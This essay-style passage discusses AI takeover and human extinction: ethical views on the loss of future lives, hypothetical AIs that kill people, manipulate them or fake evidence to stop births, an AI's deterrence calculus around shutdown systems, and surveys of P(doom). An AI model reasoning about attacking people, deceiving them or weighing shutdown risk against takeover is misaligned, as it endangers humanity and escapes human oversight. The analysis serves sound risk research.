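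Derek Parfit gave the best-known example of a further-loss view in 1984. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild. On an equivalence view, killing the last 1% would only add about 80 million deaths to the roughly 7.9 billion in the smaller war.

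The loss of future lives could be enormous. If eight billion people lived in every century for the next ten million years, there would be 800 trillion of them, or 100,000 for each person alive today. Someone who weighted all these lives equally would consider the deaths of everyone now living a very small part of the loss from extinction.

### Three ways to empty the Earth

Suppose an AI could bring about a world without people in any of three ways. It could kill everyone instantly and without warning. It could use honest arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, then care for the last generation so that they lived long and contented lives. Or it could fake medical evidence that every child born from now on would have a short life full of pain.

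| | Equivalence views | Further-loss views | Most pro-extinctionist views |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sudden killing** | Terrible, because it cuts short eight billion lives | Terrible, and the loss of the future makes it much worse | A terrible way to reach a better state |
| **Honest, childless decline** | Not bad | Very bad, though nobody dies early | Good |
| **Decline by deception** | Bad if it harms or wrongs the people deceived | About as bad as the honest decline, with a wrong added | A wrongful way to reach a better state |

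The first row depends on the assumption that death harms people even when it is painless. The ancient philosopher Epicurus denied this, arguing that a dead person no longer exists to be harmed. Someone who accepted both his view and an equivalence view would find little wrong with the outcome of an instant massacre. Most people would see that as a reason to reject Epicurus's view.

Opinions differ most about the honest decline. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian, thought morality requires us to make people happy but not to create more of them, so he saw no duty to keep the species going if everyone freely chose to stop having children. Henry Sidgwick, a 19th-century utilitarian, thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable if human lives were happy on average. David Benatar, who argues that being born is always a harm, would welcome the decline but condemn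 the killing.

The decline might not be as painless as the example assumes. Samuel Scheffler argues that people who knew humanity was about to end would lose interest in much of what they now value. For example, a researcher might see little point in working on a cancer treatment that would take 50 years to develop if nobody would be left to use it. Benatar accepts that the last people might suffer so much that it could be justified to have some children and spread the decline over several generations. An AI could provide the last generation with nurses and food, but giving them a reason to start long-term projects would be harder.

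In the third case, nobody dies early either. If an equivalence view counts only suffering and early death, the only harm is the grief of people who wanted children, and an AI might be able to soothe that. But some versions also consider what people could reasonably agree to. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that letting humanity end would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on people now alive. An AI that tricks people out of having children has such an effect on them, even if they never find out.

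Honest persuasion may also be hard to distinguish from deception when the persuader is far cleverer than its audience. An AI could say only true things but leave out every good argument for having children. Its listeners would think they had chosen freely, and they might not be able to check. A decline that people really did choose freely is therefore less likely than it first appears, and anyone who uses an equivalence view to excuse a decline should want strong evidence that the AI did not manipulate people.

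What comes after humanity also matters, at least on a further-loss view. *Unpicking Extinction* describes Nick Bostrom's "uninhabited society", which is technologically advanced but contains no one who is conscious or whose welfare matters. If the AIs were conscious and had good lives, some people would think the world had lost much less. But an AI that killed everyone might leave the same kind of successors as one that waited, so this doesn't obviously favour either course. A reader of the overview disagrees, saying it is hard to think of anyone who would murder you as a worthy successor.

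### Killing and letting die

An AI that waited for an asteroid to strike would not have killed anyone in the ordinary sense. Most people think pushing a stranger into a river is worse than failing to pull one out, and they may be tempted to judge a waiting AI more leniently than one that killed people for the same reason.

James Rachels challenged the moral distinction between killing and letting die in 1975. He imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other comes in intending to do the same, but sees the boy slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. The man watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. The second man hardly seems better than the first. An AI that wanted people gone, and waited only because waiting was safer, would be much like the second man.

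The distinction between killing and letting die is more convincing when the bystander had nothing to do with the danger. Someone who walks past a drowning stranger leaves the stranger no worse off than if nobody had come by. An AI that has taken all power usually can't make that defence. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. If an AI confiscated people's rockets and then let an asteroid hit them, it would have taken away their means of protecting themselves, like a jailer who locks someone up and stops bringing food.

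One way to judge such cases is to ask whether people would have survived if the AI had never taken power. If they would have deflected the asteroid themselves, letting it strike is close to killing them. If they could not have built anything to stop it, the AI looks more like the passer-by, although one might still think it has a duty to act because it controls all the rockets. The answer also becomes harder to work out as time passes, because nobody can say what humanity would have been able to do 87,000 years from now if it had kept its laboratories.

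Humanity could also die out through falling birth rates. Fertility is already below replacement in much of the world, so an AI that did nothing might only allow a decline that would have happened anyway. But people who still governed themselves could try to reverse it, with money for parents or shorter working hours, while people without power might not be able to. Nobody would die sooner, so the AI would be letting only the species die, which is a serious wrong only if you accept a further-loss view.

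### Matching defences to motives

If the main danger is a fairly weak AI that kills people to win a war, ordinary defences against disasters would help. Stockpiled protective masks, early detection of new diseases and fast vaccine production would make an engineered pandemic less deadly. RAND's researchers thought isolated communities would be the hardest to reach, so refuges with their own food and water could save enough people to continue the species.

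Redwood Research points out that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. If many different AIs went rogue, it would be more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death, for instance from a pandemic. Defences could therefore save lives even if they didn't prevent an eventual takeover. An AI might also spare people for a while because it needed human allies, so keeping it dependent on human help for longer could reduce deaths.

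The same defences would do very little to protect people from industrial growth. A refuge stocked for ten years would get its occupants through a pandemic, but not through a permanent loss of sunlight or an average temperature of 70°C. The AI could also take the refuge apart for materials. After a takeover, people would depend on the AI to leave them a habitat, so any useful measures would have to be taken beforehand. Developers could try to give AIs some concern for people, and governments could try to prevent a race between several AIs, since an AI that slowed down to spare the Earth might lose.

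A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of any creature that matters morally, and that this might be easier to produce than love of humanity. Such an AI would leave people alone because they were already there, as it would a species of intelligent octopuses. This might stop it from paving over a city. But the commenter adds that the AI would not want to create humans if there were none. It might therefore stand by while humanity died out from falling births, even though it would never have attacked anyone.

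If an AI would kill people mainly because it feared them, a credible agreement could make an attack less likely. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of losing everything if it attacks. It has reason to attack if it faces a 20% chance of being shut down if it doesn't attack, but not if an agreement cuts that chance to 5%.

But people could also make themselves look too harmless. If they dismantled their emergency shutdown systems to show good faith, the chance that they would stop a peaceful AI might fall further, to 2%, but the chance that they would defeat an attack might fall to 1%. Attacking would then be the better choice for the AI again. Both risks come partly from the same equipment, so an agreement that only disarms one side can remove the deterrent against an attack.

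The best measures for deterring an AI make attacking people riskier for it without making peace riskier. A system that can shut the AI down at any moment makes both riskier. Vaccines, refuges and power stations that people can run by hand mainly make attacking riskier, because they matter little to an AI that leaves people alone. Pandemic defences would therefore be useful against an AI that sees people as a threat, as well as against a weak one, provided that the AI knew about them before it decided whether to attack.

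A slow decline gives people the most time to notice. At 1.5 children per woman, a population that has already begun to shrink takes about 60 years to halve, and anyone can follow this in official statistics. But people could lose control much sooner. If companies and governments handed over most of their decisions to AIs within 20 years, a process Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, people might understand the problem and be unable to do anything about it. They would need to act while birth rates still looked like an ordinary policy problem. Keeping the power to reverse AIs' decisions would therefore be more useful than any population forecast.

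### Does any of this matter before a takeover?

Preventing a takeover is more useful than nearly all these measures, because it would remove most of the danger whatever the AI's motive. Greenblatt therefore doubts that the chance of extinction after a takeover should influence people's actions much. In his notes for Redwood Research, he writes that on typical views it should make little difference whether you expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, or whether the chance of literal extinction is 10% or 90%. People would lose control in either case, and the future would probably be much less good.

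The expected death tolls support him. If the chance of a takeover is 10%, the lower figure means about 200 million expected deaths and the higher one about 720 million. Both exceed the death toll of the Second World War, so both justify a huge effort to prevent a takeover. Christiano similarly writes in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that he finds the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and that he also cares whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation.

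Greenblatt has another reason not to make the argument depend on everyone dying, which he gives to Soares: that claim is extremely sensitive to details of the future that nobody can predict. His own estimates show this. He first gave a 50% chance that misaligned AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover. He lowered this to about a third when someone questioned it, and a later correction suggests about 20%. His view that a takeover would be very bad did not change.

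The difference could still matter when preventing a takeover would itself kill people. Suppose a government could stop one only by fighting a war that would kill half of humanity. The war would kill more people than the takeover if the takeover would kill 25% of people on average, but fewer if it would kill 90%. Someone who cared mostly about human freedom or the distant future might fight in both cases, but someone who cared mostly about the people now alive would need to know the takeover's expected death toll. Greenblatt's claim is about moderate disagreements and typical views, and it seems right for the more ordinary choice of how much effort to put into safety.

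Shulman's concern is honesty. He argues that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If someone who is mainly worried about the distant future tells them that AI will almost certainly kill them, and this is false, that person has frightened them into supporting a cause for a false reason. Shulman compares this to a climate activist who falsely says that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill everyone.

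He also thinks people should be especially careful to check claims that suit them. A prediction of certain death is very effective at getting attention. Someone who already wants AI development to stop could, without intending to deceive anyone, repeat it for years and never examine it as closely as they would an inconvenient claim.

Soares denies that he has misled anyone. He says he has spent little time on exactly how people might survive because he mostly cares about making the future of the universe wonderful. If an AI used nearly all of the universe for something worthless, the survival of a few humans in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid would do little to reduce the loss. This makes sense on a further-loss view that counts people who might have lived around other stars, because even a humanity that survived for ten million years on Earth would have lost almost everything it might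 have had.

Soares also insists that he does mean death. He thinks every plausible way a misaligned AI might treat people involves something he would count as dying. He accepts that aliens might later restore them from stored information, but doesn't think he has to mention this every time he warns of death. Many people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about deadly dangers without adding that death may not be the end.

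That is a fair answer to the complaint about exotic possibilities, but not to Shulman's main objection. Shulman thinks an AI might simply leave people a habitat, which would not be an afterlife. Soares can still warn people that they will die if he believes it, but his listeners deserve to know that he has not studied the alternatives closely and that other researchers disagree. Soares also suspects that people who say they care mostly about themselves and their families would change their minds if they thought about it more. He may be right, but then he could persuade them by telling them about the loss of the future, without claiming that they will die.

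Greenblatt, Shulman and Soares could therefore all be right, since Greenblatt is discussing what to do, Shulman what to tell people, and Soares what would be lost. How much would be lost depends heavily on ethics. On an equivalence view, an AI that let everyone live out their lives would avoid most of what makes extinction bad, even if it took the rest of the universe. On some further-loss views, it would avoid hardly any of it.

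### Four forecasts of about 10%

One reader of the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* was surprised that so many people expected survivors. The reader asked whether "P(doom)", a popular name for someone's estimate of the risk from AI, measures the chance of an AI with the wrong aims, of everyone dying, or just of a bad outcome. People often compare these estimates without settling what they measure, and a figure of about 10% can mean very different things.

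AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of a December 2024 survey of people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The results came out in September 2026. The median answer to the main question about extreme risk was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

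*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the previous survey, from 2023, which asked for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A person who expected nobody to die could still answer 10%. Portfolio warns that the figure is not the chance of extinction alone.

Other forecasts set a different condition, a deadline or both:

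- The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert gives this a 10% chance of happening by 2100. If progress is slow, the figure is 2%.
- Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).
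- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing special is done. Here "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Deadline | Does a takeover that kills nobody count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Extinction, or disempowerment that is similarly permanent and severe | None | Yes, if it is severe and permanent |
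| Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | No |
| Hubinger | Everyone dies | About 2036 | No |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | For example, a million deaths or a $100 billion loss | 2030 | Possibly, if it is expensive enough |

A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, so the condition in the second row requires at least 800 times as many deaths as the one in the last. Hubinger's forecast requires the worst outcome, and only the 2030 forecast allows less time. His estimate is much more alarming than the others, though someone who read only the percentages might think the forecasters agreed.

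To turn the AI Impacts figure into a chance of extinction, you have to assume how often an AI takeover would lead to extinction. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and expects either to come only from a takeover. If she accepts Greenblatt's guess that a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction, she should put extinction at 2.5%. If she thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that a takeover would nearly always kill everyone, she should put it close to 10%. She would answer the survey question the same way in both cases, so the survey can't show which belief AI researchers hold.

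Small changes in a question can also affect the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which describes the 2023 survey, reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. The median answer to the main question doubled from 5% to 10% between the two surveys, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small change of opinion near the middle could move the median from 5% to 10%.

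The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5% when the Harvard event's organisers asked their audience an adapted version of the question before the event began. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and the organisers had added a phrase about AI development continuing "unimpeded", so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the wording.

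Dates are just as easy to confuse. The Los Angeles Times quotes Hubinger's estimate for the next decade, but the summary at the top of the article applies it to "this decade". If that means before 2030, it cuts his period by more than half. Someone who expects an AI to spend years building robots before it attacks could think most of the danger falls in the omitted years.

A slow decline would fit badly into any forecast with an early deadline. If an AI persuaded everyone to stop having children tomorrow, humanity would be certain to die out, but Hubinger's forecast for the next decade would still turn out wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's numerical threshold, by contrast, could be met without a single early death. After about 50 years without births, the youngest people would be around 50, and more than 10% of the population would die in any five-year period from old age and other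 ordinary causes. The forecasters would then have to decide whether that counted as a catastrophe caused by AI.
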